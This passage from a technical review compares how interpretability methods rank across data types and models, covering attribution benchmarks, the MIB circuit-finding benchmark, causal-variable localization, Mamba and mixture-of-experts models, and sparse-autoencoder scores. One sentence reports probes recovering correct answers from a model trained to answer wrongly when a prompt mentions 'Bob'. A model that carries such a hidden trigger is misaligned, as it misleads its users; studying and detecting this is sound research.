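The supplement's scores give lower correlations, averaging about 0.1 for ResNet-50 and ViT whether the field or the network changes. Both versions of the scores therefore show weak transfer between fields, and neither shows that architecture matters more than field. Changing the field also changes the weights, because each medical dataset has its own fine-tuned network, so some of the reordering might occur even if the same network were retrained on the same scans.

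### What it means to remove a feature

The comparison above at least uses pixels throughout. Outside images, removing a feature is a different operation.

| Feature | Common ways to remove it | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Paint it black, grey or an average colour | Very little for one pixel, because its neighbours show nearly the same thing; a large hole looks unlike any training image |
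| Word | Delete it or insert a mask symbol | The grammar and the meaning of the other words |
| Time step | Insert an average value or noise | The rhythm of the signal, although neighbouring steps still carry much of the information |
| Table column | Insert an average or a value from another row | The combination of values, which may become impossible |
| Atom | Blank its properties or delete it with its bonds | The connections between the remaining atoms |

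Suppose a classifier gives "The film was not bad" a 0.8 probability of being positive. Deleting "not" might lower the probability to 0.1. If the deletion only removed information, the probability should move towards 0.5, but it also reverses the sentence's meaning. The score includes the whole drop of 0.7 in the importance of "not".

The columns of a table depend on each other. If software replaces a 20-year-old's "years in current job" with the average of 12, the row describes someone who started the job at age eight. The network's output for this row is weak evidence of how it treats real applicants.

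A graph network represents a molecule as atoms joined by bonds and repeatedly updates each atom using information from its neighbours. Deleting an atom in the middle removes its own contribution and also stops information passing between the atoms on either side, so the change in output mixes the two effects.

The number of features also matters. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 features, while a table may have only seven columns, so removing one feature removes 0.002% of the photograph but 14% of the table. Scattered pixels may barely affect the output, as in the faithfulness tests discussed earlier, but a single column can decide it. The same formula can therefore measure mostly noise for images but a model's real dependence on its features for tables.

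### Tables

Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) built *OpenXAI*, an early benchmark for tabular data. It contains seven real datasets on credit, income, criminal justice and health, and one synthetic dataset. They trained a logistic regression and a neural network with two hidden layers on each dataset, then compared six explanation methods and random scores.

Logistic regression multiplies each column by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

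F(x) = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Agarwal and colleagues used the coefficients as the correct explanation. On a home-equity credit dataset, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients had a rank correlation of 1.000 with these coefficients. LIME reached 0.946, while SHAP and gradient×input reached only 0.291.

The plain gradient gets a perfect score by definition, because the gradient of F is the list of coefficients multiplied by one positive number and so always has the same order. Gradient×input also multiplies each coefficient by its input value, which can change the order. If w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1, the first column has the larger coefficient, but at x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 3 the products wᵢxᵢ are 0.2 and 3. Both orders are correct, but the benchmark counts only the coefficient order as right.

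Integrated Gradients almost certainly got its perfect score because the software leaves out the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) from the standard formula, which would be another case of the same name being used for two calculations. On this model, the standard formula gives wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) times a common factor. Like gradient×input, this result depends on the applicant's values, so it could not match the order of the coefficients on 1,000 different rows.

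OpenXAI also measures how much the predicted probability changes when it perturbs the most important columns. On average across datasets and models, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did best. For a logistic regression, this again follows partly from the definitions, because a small change in a column affects the output in proportion to the coefficient, whatever the column's current value.

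SmoothGrad was about as unstable as random scores in the logistic regression tests on tabular data. It was also the least stable of the 11 methods Kowsar and colleagues tested on photographs, on all three networks. This pattern didn't extend to medical images. With ViT, SmoothGrad's sensitivity fell from 0.897 on photographs to 0.041 or less on nine of the ten medical datasets.

### Text

*M4* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) used one set of faithfulness metrics for both photographs and film reviews. The researchers tested nine image networks and five language models, standardized each metric within a model and added up the results. No explanation method did well on every model.

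Five methods ran on all four vision transformers and all five language models: Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, Generic Attribution, and two versions of Bidirectional Explanations. The last three were made for transformers. The average correlation between models' rankings of these methods, calculated from the published scores, is 0.73 among the vision transformers, 0.48 among the language models, and 0.17 between the two groups.

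Integrated Gradients causes much of this gap. It ranked fourth or fifth of the five methods on three of the four vision transformers, but first or second on four of the five language models. SmoothGrad came last on every language model. Li and colleagues suggest this is because SmoothGrad adds noise to the numerical representations of words, and the right amount of noise is hard to find.

The ranking covers only five methods, and two are versions of the same one. The image and language models also differ in training and size, not only in the kind of data. The overall score may combine different metrics too, because a plot of the individual metrics shows five for images but only three for text.

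Mersha, Yigezu and Kalita (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI Techniques for Encoder-Based Language Models*, tested every combination of six explanation methods, five language models and two datasets (long film reviews and tweets). Their main score measures how well the words a method ranks as most important match those chosen by three machine-learning experts in 100 texts from each dataset.

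On this score, the ranking changes less between datasets than between models. The average correlation is 0.89 between datasets for the same model and 0.71 between models on the same dataset. On both datasets, LRP ranked second for the smallest model, TinyBERT, and fifth for the largest, DeBERTa. LIME ranked first in nine of the ten combinations of model and dataset, and third in the other, BERT-base on tweets.

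These figures probably overstate how well rankings transfer between fields. Both datasets are for classifying the sentiment of text, so they differ much less than photographs and CT scans do. Agreement with experts is also different from faithfulness.

The robustness rankings look even more consistent, with the same order in all ten combinations. But the metric is the difference between raw scores before and after a small edit, so it can favour methods that produce small numbers, as Kiourti and colleagues' robustness score can. Attention weights add up to one over a whole text, which may be enough to explain why the attention method ranks first.

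### Brain recordings

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp. In *EEG-Xplain*, Ma and Wang (2026) applied six methods to five EEG models (four transformers and one state-space model, EEGMamba) on three datasets. Their software treats electrodes, time segments and frequency bands as three kinds of feature. It replaces an electrode's signal with its average, replaces a time segment with noise of the same mean and variance, and filters out a frequency band.

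To measure faithfulness, Ma and Wang mask one electrode at a time and correlate the drops in output with the electrodes' attributions. On normal recordings from a hospital dataset, occlusion scored 0.991 on EEGMamba and −0.412 on a transformer called BIOT. They conclude that the best method depends on the model.

The negative score is surprising because occlusion itself masks features and records the drop, which should almost guarantee a good score on this metric. With the same BIOT model, occlusion scored 0.762 on abnormal recordings. The published table names only one patient for each class, so these differences may partly reflect the individual recordings.

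The framework also measures agreement between methods, as the average Spearman correlation between their electrode rankings. Ma and Wang treat high agreement as a sign of a reliable explanation, but their results on BIOT show that methods can rank electrodes similarly and still score low on faithfulness, which the framework tests by masking electrodes. For abnormal recordings, Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP, SHAP and LIME had average agreement scores between 0.59 and 0.68 but faithfulness scores between −0.02 and 0.27.

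Some of the variation comes from the models. For abnormal recordings on a transformer called CBraMod, every method except Grad-CAM scored above 0.95, while on BIOT only occlusion scored above 0.5. Ma and Wang suggest that BIOT and another model, LaBraM, may have learned the task less well, which would leave less of a stable pattern to explain.

Scores also depend on the choice of feature. Occlusion scored 0.991 on CBraMod for electrodes but −0.700 for time segments in a dataset of brief events. CBraMod divides a recording into only five segments, so single correlations are unreliable. A random order of five segments has an 8 in 120 chance of scoring 0.8 or more, and four methods scored exactly 0.8 on the time segments.

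### Molecules

Chemistry has an advantage over most fields because a task can depend on a known group of atoms. *B-XAIC Dataset* (2025) uses real molecules and marks the atoms and bonds that a correct explanation should highlight. It also includes cases where a correct explanation highlights nothing. A method that always highlights something will fail these cases, even if it finds the right group whenever there is one. An ordinary deletion curve can't detect this failure because it needs only a ranking of features, which every method can supply.

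Research on this benchmark shows little so far about whether rankings carry over between architectures. *Fragment-Wise Interpretability in Graph Neural Networks via Molecule Decomposition and Contribution Analysis* (2025) compared the accuracy of several graph networks on it but, following the benchmark's recommendation, reported explanation scores only for the most accurate design, GIN. This avoids explaining networks that have not learned the task, but it leaves unknown whether the ranking would change on other designs.

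In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) set the weights of 14 graph networks by hand so that each detects a particular chemical pattern. They also built a network that detects its pattern reliably but causes Integrated Gradients to spread attribution across the molecule. A method can therefore fail because of how a network carries out its task, even when the data and the correct answer are ordinary.

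### Does any method do well in every field?

No method in these studies keeps its ranking across application fields and kinds of data. Grad-CAM leads on photographs with ViT, but its scores on EEG models are mostly poor. Ma and Wang point out that it relies on an image-like layout, which their transformers don't provide. Integrated Gradients does well on medical volumes in LATEC and on most of Li and colleagues' language models, but poorly on most of their vision transformers.

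LIME does well on text and tables. LATEC ranked it near the top on point clouds but near the bottom on images. Its linear model is easier to fit with 20 columns or a short sentence than with hundreds of image patches. The metrics may also be biased towards LIME. Li and colleagues note that its calculation partly overlaps with deletion tests, since both alter the input and record the output.

A method designed for one architecture may not keep its ranking across kinds of data either. In Li and colleagues' tests, one of the two versions of Bidirectional Explanations ranked first on all four vision transformers but on only one of the five language models.

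Whether the data or the model affects rankings more seems to depend on how large each change is. In Mersha and colleagues' study, rankings were similar for two sets of English sentiment texts but varied more between language models. In Kowsar and colleagues' study, moving from photographs to scans changed the rankings at least as much as changing the network did. Mersha and colleagues also trained copies of the same model from different random seeds, but they used the copies to score each method's consistency and did not compare rankings between them. It is therefore unclear how much of the disagreement between fields comes from training new weights alone.

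## Do circuit-finding methods rank the same across language models and tasks?

Attribution methods score the input, so every new kind of data changes what they have to remove. Circuit-finding methods score the connections inside a language model, which are the same whether the model is adding numbers or completing a story. The rankings of these methods might therefore carry over more easily. The main evidence comes from a 2025 benchmark with two scores, and the rankings look stable on only one of them.

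### Patching one signal at a time

The basic experiment is activation patching. A language model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The researcher writes a second, counterfactual prompt with a different answer, for instance one in which Mary gives the apple to John. The model runs on the counterfactual prompt while software records the signal from one component. It then runs on the original prompt with that one signal swapped for the recorded one. If the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" drops, the component carried information about the answer. In symbols, for a component e, an original prompt x and a counterfactual x′,

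effect(e) = m(x with e's signal taken from x′) − m(x)

where m is the logit difference, the gap between the raw scores (logits) that the model gives to the two answers.

In a transformer, the components are usually attention heads, which move information between word positions, and MLPs, which process each position separately. Patching a node changes what every later component receives from it, while patching an edge changes what only one later component receives from it.

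Exact patching needs a separate run for every edge and prompt. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects together from slopes:

effect(e) ≈ (signal in x′ − signal in x) × slope of m with respect to the signal

EAP takes two forward passes and one backward pass (*Locate, Steer, and Improve*, 2026). Like saliency maps, it relies on the slope at the original prompt, so where that slope is zero, it estimates no effect even if the patch would change the answer.

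A variant called EAP-IG applies the remedy from Integrated Gradients by averaging the slope over several steps between the two prompts. These steps blend the prompts' word representations in EAP-IG-inputs and their internal signals in EAP-IG-activations.

### What the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark keeps fixed

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared these methods under shared conditions. MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, has four tasks:

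- indirect object identification, the "Mary and John" task
- addition and subtraction of numbers with up to two digits
- multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, with the answer in the prompt
- school science questions from a dataset called ARC, split into Easy and Challenge

The four language models are GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters), Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). The researchers also trained a small model to contain a known circuit for the indirect-object task, so they could check the recovered edges directly.

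Every prompt has a fixed counterfactual, because the counterfactual partly defines the task. If the counterfactual replaces a name with a random one, the circuit only has to rank the right name above the random one. To limit overfitting, participants upload their circuits to a server, which scores them on a private test set. The indirect-object prompts in that set contain names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

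To score a circuit C, MIB patches everything outside it with counterfactual signals and computes its faithfulness:

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here N is the full model and ∅ is the empty circuit, with every component patched. If the logit difference is 3 for the full model, −3 for the empty circuit and 1.5 for the circuit, then f = 4.5/6 = 0.75. Faithfulness can exceed 1, because a circuit may leave out components that make the right answer less likely.

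MIB measures f at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and computes two areas, where k is the share of edges kept:

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

CPR (circuit performance ratio) measures how well a circuit does the task, so higher is better. CMD (circuit-model distance) measures how far a circuit departs from the full model's behavior, including its mistakes, so 0 is best.

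Both areas depend mostly on large circuits. MIB joins the measured points with straight lines, so the circuits with 20% and 50% of the edges together get 60% of the total weight. Circuits with 1% of the edges or fewer together get about 1.4%, although people can hope to read only small circuits. The same rule explains why random circuits score about 0.75 on CMD. They reproduce none of the full model's behaviour until half the edges are in place, which adds 0.5 to the score, and then rise to match the full model, which adds another 0.25.

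### How far the CMD ranking carries over

The table shows some of MIB's CMD scores. Node attribution patching applies EAP to whole components. The information flow routes method keeps an edge if the sender's output closely resembles the receiver's input, without intervening on the model.

| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 | Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 | Indirect object, Gemma-2 | Indirect object, Llama-3.1 | ARC Easy, Llama-3.1 | ARC Challenge, Llama-3.1 |
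|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| EAP with average signals | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Node attribution patching | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Node attribution patching with IG | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
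| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Random circuit | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

MIB doesn't report rank correlations, but they can be calculated from its scores. For the seven methods with scores on every model, the Spearman correlation on the indirect-object task is 1.0 between Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 and 0.93 between GPT-2 and Gemma-2. It averages 0.96 over all six pairs of models. Rankings agree less across tasks on Llama-3.1 than across models. The correlation is 0.79 between the indirect-object task and ARC Easy, and it averages 0.81 over all pairs of Llama's five tasks (counting the two halves of ARC separately).

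These figures are far above the 0.35 that Nishankar and colleagues found for image networks, but they overstate how consistent the rankings are. Four of the seven methods are versions of EAP, and all four beat the other three in nine of the eleven combinations of model and task. The two node methods lose partly because MIB counts a node as all of its outgoing edges when it measures circuit size.

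If the four EAP versions always beat the other three methods but the order within each group were random, the expected correlation would still be 0.75. The correlation of 0.79 between Llama's tasks is hardly higher than this split alone would produce. The agreement on the indirect-object task is more impressive, because Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 rank all seven methods in the same order. Even with the split, this would happen by chance only once in 144 times.

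When only the four EAP versions are compared, the correlation between Llama's rankings on the indirect-object task and ARC Easy drops from 0.79 to 0.27, and the correlation between the indirect-object task and ARC Challenge drops from 0.82 to −0.26. Four methods are too few for precise figures, and rounding leaves three of them tied on Llama's indirect-object task. Still, the method to recommend depends on the setting. On the indirect-object task with Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2, EAP-IG-activations ranks first, EAP-IG-inputs second and EAP third. On ARC Challenge with Llama-3.1, these three finish in the reverse order, and EAP with average signals ranks above both IG versions.

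Plain EAP's lead over the version with average signals is also partly due to the test, because MIB evaluates circuits with the same counterfactual signals that plain EAP uses to find them. Mueller and colleagues expected this advantage. Occlusion ranks well on metrics that hide square patches for a similar reason.

### Methods and models that drop out

A calculation restricted to methods with complete scores excludes exact edge patching, the most striking failure. Exact edge patching computes the effects that EAP only estimates, so it should be at least as good. On GPT-2's indirect-object task it had the best CMD, 0.02, but on Qwen-2.5 it scored 0.49 and came ninth of ten methods. It also did worse than random at recovering the edges of the known circuit. The correlation between the GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5 rankings is 0.47 across all ten methods that ran on both models, and rises to 0.89 when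 exact patching is excluded.

Mueller and colleagues offer two explanations. Exact patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples. It also measures the effect of each edge separately, and those effects may not predict what happens when many edges change together.

*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) quantifies this gap. A cubic function of two signals has ten coefficients, but changing one signal at a time can determine only seven independent quantities, which leaves 30% undetermined. With five signals, one-at-a-time patching determines 16 of 56 and misses 71.4%. But EAP has the same limitation and did well on Qwen-2.5, so interactions can't fully explain the failure there.

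Exact patching required too much compute to run on Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, so its rank on those models is unknown. Uniform gradient sampling, which learns which edges to keep, required too much memory to run on the same two models. It scored 0.03 on both smaller models.

MIB's table also covers only 11 of the 20 possible combinations of its four models and five tasks. GPT-2 can't do most of the tasks (it answers 6% of the colour questions correctly), and a circuit for a task that the model can't do would mean little. Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 split numbers into separate digits, so MIB leaves them out of the arithmetic task. Only the indirect-object task has results for all four models, and only Llama-3.1 has results for every task. The indirect-object task is also one of the most studied in the field, and researchers developed several of these methods on it.

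### The ranking under the other score

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a competition based on MIB, also includes the CPR scores. Six of the seven methods, all except information flow routes, have scores for every model. For these six, transfer looks very different under the two scores.

| Comparison | Correlation under CMD | Correlation under CPR |
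|---|---|---|
| Indirect object: Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Llama-3.1: indirect object and colour questions | 0.88 | −0.54 |

The node methods cause much of the second drop. On Llama-3.1 they have the two lowest CPR scores on the indirect-object task (0.26 and 0.42) and the two highest on the colour questions (1.69 and 1.87). The private test set for the colour questions has only 50 items, so some of this may be noise. But the change in rank is large, and the node methods also score above 1 on the colour questions with Gemma-2.

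CPR has no upper limit, which makes it an odd measure of how well a circuit explains a model. EAP-IG-inputs reached 3.20 on Gemma-2's indirect-object task, so its circuits favored the right answer about three times as strongly as the full model did, relative to the empty circuit. Its CMD on the same task is 0.04. If both figures described the same circuits, CMD would be at least 2.20, because the average distance between f and 1 can't be smaller than the distance between the average of f and 1. Presumably the CPR circuits keep the edges with the highest positive scores, and the CMD circuits keep those with the largest scores of either sign. If so, "EAP-IG-inputs" refers to two ways of building a circuit, and the CPR and CMD columns don't rank the same methods.

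### The 2025 competition and later entries

Three teams entered eight circuit-finding methods in the competition. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) averaged the edge scores of several methods. Their best version combined three forms of EAP with edge pruning, a slower method that learns which edges to keep. Another team re-estimated the EAP-IG scores on resampled data and dropped edges whose scores kept changing sign. A third team scored whole paths from input to output.

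Mondorf and colleagues report the best overall results on the leaderboard for both scores. Arad and colleagues see "no clear winner" and conclude that the best method seems to depend on the metric. The disagreement is hard to settle because the averaging method has results for only three of the eleven model-task combinations: GPT-2 on the indirect-object task, and Qwen-2.5 on that task and the colour questions.

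The other two entries show that a good score on one model and task does not guarantee a good score on another. The path method had a CMD of 0.02 on the indirect-object task with GPT-2 but 0.57 with Qwen-2.5, almost the same decline as exact edge patching. The resampling method matched or came close to the best CMD in most of the nine model-task combinations where it was tested, but scored 0.45 on the colour questions with Llama, where plain EAP scored 0.09.

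More recent papers add methods but little evidence about transfer. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tested RelP, a modified form of gradient attribution, on Llama 3.1. Compared with scores copied from the original MIB paper, RelP had the best CMD on three tasks and the second best on two. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora and colleagues (2026) retuned and reran the main gradient baselines instead of copying scores. This is fairer to the older methods, but baselines with the same name may have different scores in the two papers.

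Matryoshka attribution learns its scores by training on MIB's circuit task. When *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) tested it on a new set of tasks, it had the highest CPR and the worst CMD of the methods compared. Circuits that overshoot the full model would produce this pattern, since overshooting raises both CPR and the distance from 1.

### Locating a concept inside the model

A circuit shows which parts of a model matter, but not what information they hold. MIB's second track tests methods that look for a particular concept, or causal variable, in the model's internal signals. When adding two numbers, for example, a model might store whether to carry a one. The sum 17 + 25 needs a carry and 30 + 47 doesn't. The experimenter takes the features thought to hold this information in the run on 30 + 47 and inserts them into the run on 17 + 25. If the hypothesis is right, the model should now answer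 32 instead of 42. For most tasks, the score is the percentage of these swaps that produce the predicted result.

The methods differ in what they use as features. The simplest method learns to select individual neurons, which in MIB are single numbers in the model's internal vector. Others apply the same selection to sparse-autoencoder features or to principal components, the directions in which the signals vary most. Distributed alignment search starts with an advantage because it uses the hypothesis to learn new directions.

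| Concept and model | Distributed alignment search | Neurons | Sparse-autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to a colour question, Llama-3.1 | 94 | 86 | 80 |
| Answer to an ARC Easy question, Gemma-2 | 88 | 82 | 70 |
| Continent of a city, Gemma-2 | 75 | 66 | 64 |
| Carrying a one, Llama-3.1 | 54 | 47 | 38 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that sparse-autoencoder features are no better than neurons. Averaged over layers, the features score lower in all 16 comparisons, which cover four tasks and two models. The gap is sometimes only one point, and in a few cases the features score slightly higher when each method is judged by its best layer. Even so, this ranking is the most consistent across tasks and models in MIB.

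The study is also limited because it used publicly available autoencoders trained for general use and had only about 100 training examples for the colour questions. Selecting the right features from a large dictionary may require more examples than selecting from a few thousand neurons.

The scores depend on whether the hypothesized variable exists in the model, as well as on the method. On Gemma-2, every method scored near chance on the variable for carrying a one, and Mueller and colleagues suggest that the model may have no such variable. In that case a low score would be the correct result. High scores can also be misleading. In the competition, two non-linear versions of distributed alignment search raised the score for a city's continent on Llama-3.1 from 75 to 83 and 84, but Arad and colleagues warn that non-linear methods can be flexible enough to "find" a variable that the model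 doesn't contain.

### What the faithfulness score depends on

MIB held the counterfactuals and the formula constant, which removed a source of confusion that Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) had documented in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two ablated in the same way. The studies differed in whether they replaced nodes, edges or whole paths, what they replaced them with, and at which word positions.

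To see how much this matters, Miller and colleagues re-scored the best-known circuit, which other researchers had found by hand in GPT-2 for the indirect-object task. The original team reported that it recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. Scores were much higher when Miller and colleagues replaced edges instead of nodes, and lower when they replaced signals at all word positions instead of only those outside the circuit's description. The version closest to the original hypothesis, which replaced edges at specific positions, had a median score well above 100%.

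Even the choice of whether to average before or after dividing changes the result. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Calculating each prompt's percentage first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. On the real circuit, the second calculation also gave a substantially higher score. Scores on individual prompts varied so widely that a few reached tens of thousands of percent.

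Some of these choices change what is being measured rather than how precisely it is measured. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that computes the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only the position of each character. Replacing that signal with zeros removes the position information, so the edge belongs in the circuit. Replacing it with the signal from another text changes nothing, because the positions are the same in both texts, so the edge can be left out.

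An earlier study defined the correct circuit by replacing signals with zeros, but it tested search methods that replace them with signals from other texts, and the methods appeared to miss edges. When Miller and colleagues used the same replacement for both, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly. MIB's ranking is based on counterfactual replacement, so it may not hold for replacement with zeros or averages.

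### The same method can return different circuits

Fixed rules don't remove random variation. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how much circuits change when researchers repeat the search. With exact patching on GPT-2, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts for the same task was often about half its average. Exact patching involves no approximation, so this variation comes from the model itself. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

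Next, they drew 100 random resamples of each dataset and searched for a circuit in each. The Jaccard overlap between two such circuits averaged 0.56 across three models and three tasks, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their edges. The overlap was higher for new datasets from the same generator (0.79) and for paraphrased prompts (0.80). Resampling repeats some prompts and leaves out others, so each resample contains less information than a new dataset, which may explain the lower overlap. Circuits were also less stable on two versions of Llama-3.2 than on GPT-2.

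Changing the settings had a larger effect. In one test, Llama-3.2 had to name a year later than the one in the prompt. Two versions of EAP-IG-inputs, which differed in how they combined scores across prompts and what they patched in, returned circuits of 10 and 28 edges that shared only three edges, an overlap of 0.086. Yet the circuits were almost equally good, disagreeing with the full model on 20% and 19% of prompts, so a faithfulness score alone could not distinguish them.

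The results for the indirect-object task are weaker evidence of instability. Two of those circuits shared only one edge, but most of the circuits in that comparison disagreed with the full model on about 70% of prompts, and there is little reason to expect circuits that don't work to resemble each other.

A circuit with a good score isn't necessarily specific to one task, either. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* searched for circuits on mixtures of two tasks and found some that were faithful on both. Between 88% and 99% of the edges in these circuits also appeared in at least one of the circuits found for the tasks separately.

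Méloux and colleagues did not test whether this variation changes the ranking of methods. A method could return a different circuit every time and still keep the same average score. But the leading methods in MIB's table are often only 0.01 apart, and the table has no error bars. When Méloux and colleagues resampled the data, the share of prompts on which a circuit disagreed with the model varied by about 12% of its average. They recommend reporting the overlap between circuits from at least 100 resamples, and tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average overlap is above 0.8.

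### Do the tools work on models that aren't transformers?

All of MIB's language models are transformers. In 2024, several teams tried interpretability tools on recurrent models, mainly Mamba, the state-space model described earlier, and RWKV, which also carries a running memory from word to word. The tools ran and found structure, but these studies weren't designed to compare circuit-finding methods.

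*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) adapted activation patching, EAP and an automatic search that tests edges one by one to a 48-layer Mamba model. The model solved about 96% of the indirect-object prompts. Several experiments pointed to layer 39 as a bottleneck, and the automatic methods returned sparse circuits. The paper doesn't score the methods on a common metric, so it can't show whether EAP would keep its rank on Mamba.

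Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tested other tools, including steering, which adds a vector to a model's internal signals to change its behaviour. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by up to 0.15 on Mamba and 0.20 on a transformer trained on the same text. Linear probes, simple classifiers that read information from the internal signals, also worked on Mamba. They could recover the right answer from a model that had learned to give wrong ones when a prompt mentioned "Bob".

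Of the 2024 studies, *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) had the best control for random variation. The team trained sparse autoencoders on a small Mamba and on Pythia, a transformer of similar size, and looked for the Mamba feature that best matched each Pythia feature. The correlation between matched features averaged 0.74, compared with 0.76 when they matched Pythia to a copy trained from another random seed and 0.81 when they retrained only the autoencoder. By this measure, changing the architecture adds very little to the difference that a new seed makes. However, many of the closest matches were simple features that respond to a single word or punctuation mark, and similar features don't guarantee similar rankings of methods.

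Both Mamba studies found that Mamba, unlike transformers, often writes information about a word into its memory one position later, through a small convolution that mixes neighbouring words. A circuit test that patches signals only at the position of a name could therefore find the information in a transformer but miss it in Mamba. A fair comparison would have to adjust the positions, and Miller and colleagues showed that the choice of positions strongly affects the score.

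More recent work hasn't closed this gap. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) uses an analysis of Mamba's internal signals to improve the model's performance on language tasks. The improvement is evidence that the analysis is useful, but it doesn't show how different methods rank. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still lists transfer beyond transformers as an open problem.

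### Mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models are transformers in which many layers contain a large set of small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each word. Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 both have mixture-of-experts versions, with 256 and 128 experts per layer respectively, eight of which are active at a time.

Routing creates a problem for every method that relies on slopes. Suppose a later router gives expert A a score of 0.1 and expert B a score of 0, and only the higher-scoring expert runs. A patch that lowers A's score by 0.2 switches the model to B, and the output may jump. The slope at the starting point measures how the output changes while A is running, so it contains no information about B.

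In *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced experts in two or three layers at once and tested how well each method predicted the five most influential of 32 combinations. The gradient method behind EAP found 54% of the true top five on Qwen3.6 and 63% on Gemma 4, compared with 16% for random guessing. A more elaborate method, which uses second derivatives at five steps, found 63% and 78%. Their own method, which also estimates which experts the later routers will choose, found 79% and 83%.

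They then reran both models with the later choices of experts held fixed. The five-step method's prediction error fell by more than 98% on each model, while the patches kept over 90% of their average effect on the output. Because only the switching between experts changed, this test isolates a cause more cleanly than most comparisons of architectures do.

The methods ranked in the same order by prediction error on both models and all three sets of questions. This is weaker evidence that rankings transfer than it sounds, because each method adds something to the one before. Xu and colleagues' method currently takes more computation than running the patched model, so it isn't yet a practical shortcut.

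Xu and colleagues' results raise a doubt about EAP-IG, the strongest family in MIB on average. Its advantage over plain EAP comes from taking slopes at several points, but more points barely helped on mixture-of-experts models. Increasing the five-step method to twenty steps changed its error from 0.05692 to 0.05691 on Qwen3.6 and from 0.115 to 0.113 on Gemma 4. The study did not test EAP-IG or search for circuits. Running MIB's tasks on one of these models, once with normal routing and once with the experts fixed, would show whether EAP-IG keeps its lead.

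## Can scores for sparse autoencoders and written feature descriptions be trusted?

In MIB, sparse autoencoder (SAE) features were no better than single neurons at locating a concept inside a language model. That test needs a separate hypothesis for each concept, so people who design SAEs usually compare them using broader scores. Many come from one benchmark, SAEBench, and several papers from 2026 question whether these scores can distinguish better SAEs from worse ones.

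### Why SAEs need stand-in scores

The encoder half of an SAE computes the feature strengths f from a model's activations a, and the decoder half rebuilds a from those strengths and the feature directions d. In the basic design, training minimizes

loss = ‖a − Σ fₖdₖ‖² + λ Σ |fₖ|

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The λ term penalizes active features, so a larger λ leaves fewer active on each token. Newer designs such as BatchTopK drop the penalty and keep only the strongest features, fixing the average number per token.

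A low loss doesn't guarantee meaningful features. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) points out that an SAE with unlimited features could rebuild everything perfectly with one active feature at a time and explain nothing. The pressure for few active features also causes "absorption", where a feature for words that start with S may not activate on some of those words because a more specific feature already covers them.

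Researchers can't check an SAE's features against the ones a language model uses, because nobody knows what those are. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead made the comparison on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some much more frequent than others. The SAEs accounted for 71% of the variance in the activations, but three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them the most frequent ones.

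### SAEBench's main scores

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. They scored the SAEs on eight metrics, five of which matter most here.

Sparse probing tests whether a few features match a concept that people have labelled, such as "this text is in French". The method picks the k features whose average strength differs most between French and other texts, then trains a simple classifier on those features alone. High accuracy with k = 1 means a single feature nearly matches the concept.

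Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biased data, for example biographies in which every professor is male and every nurse female. The software removes the N features most associated with gender and measures how much of the lost accuracy comes back on balanced data:

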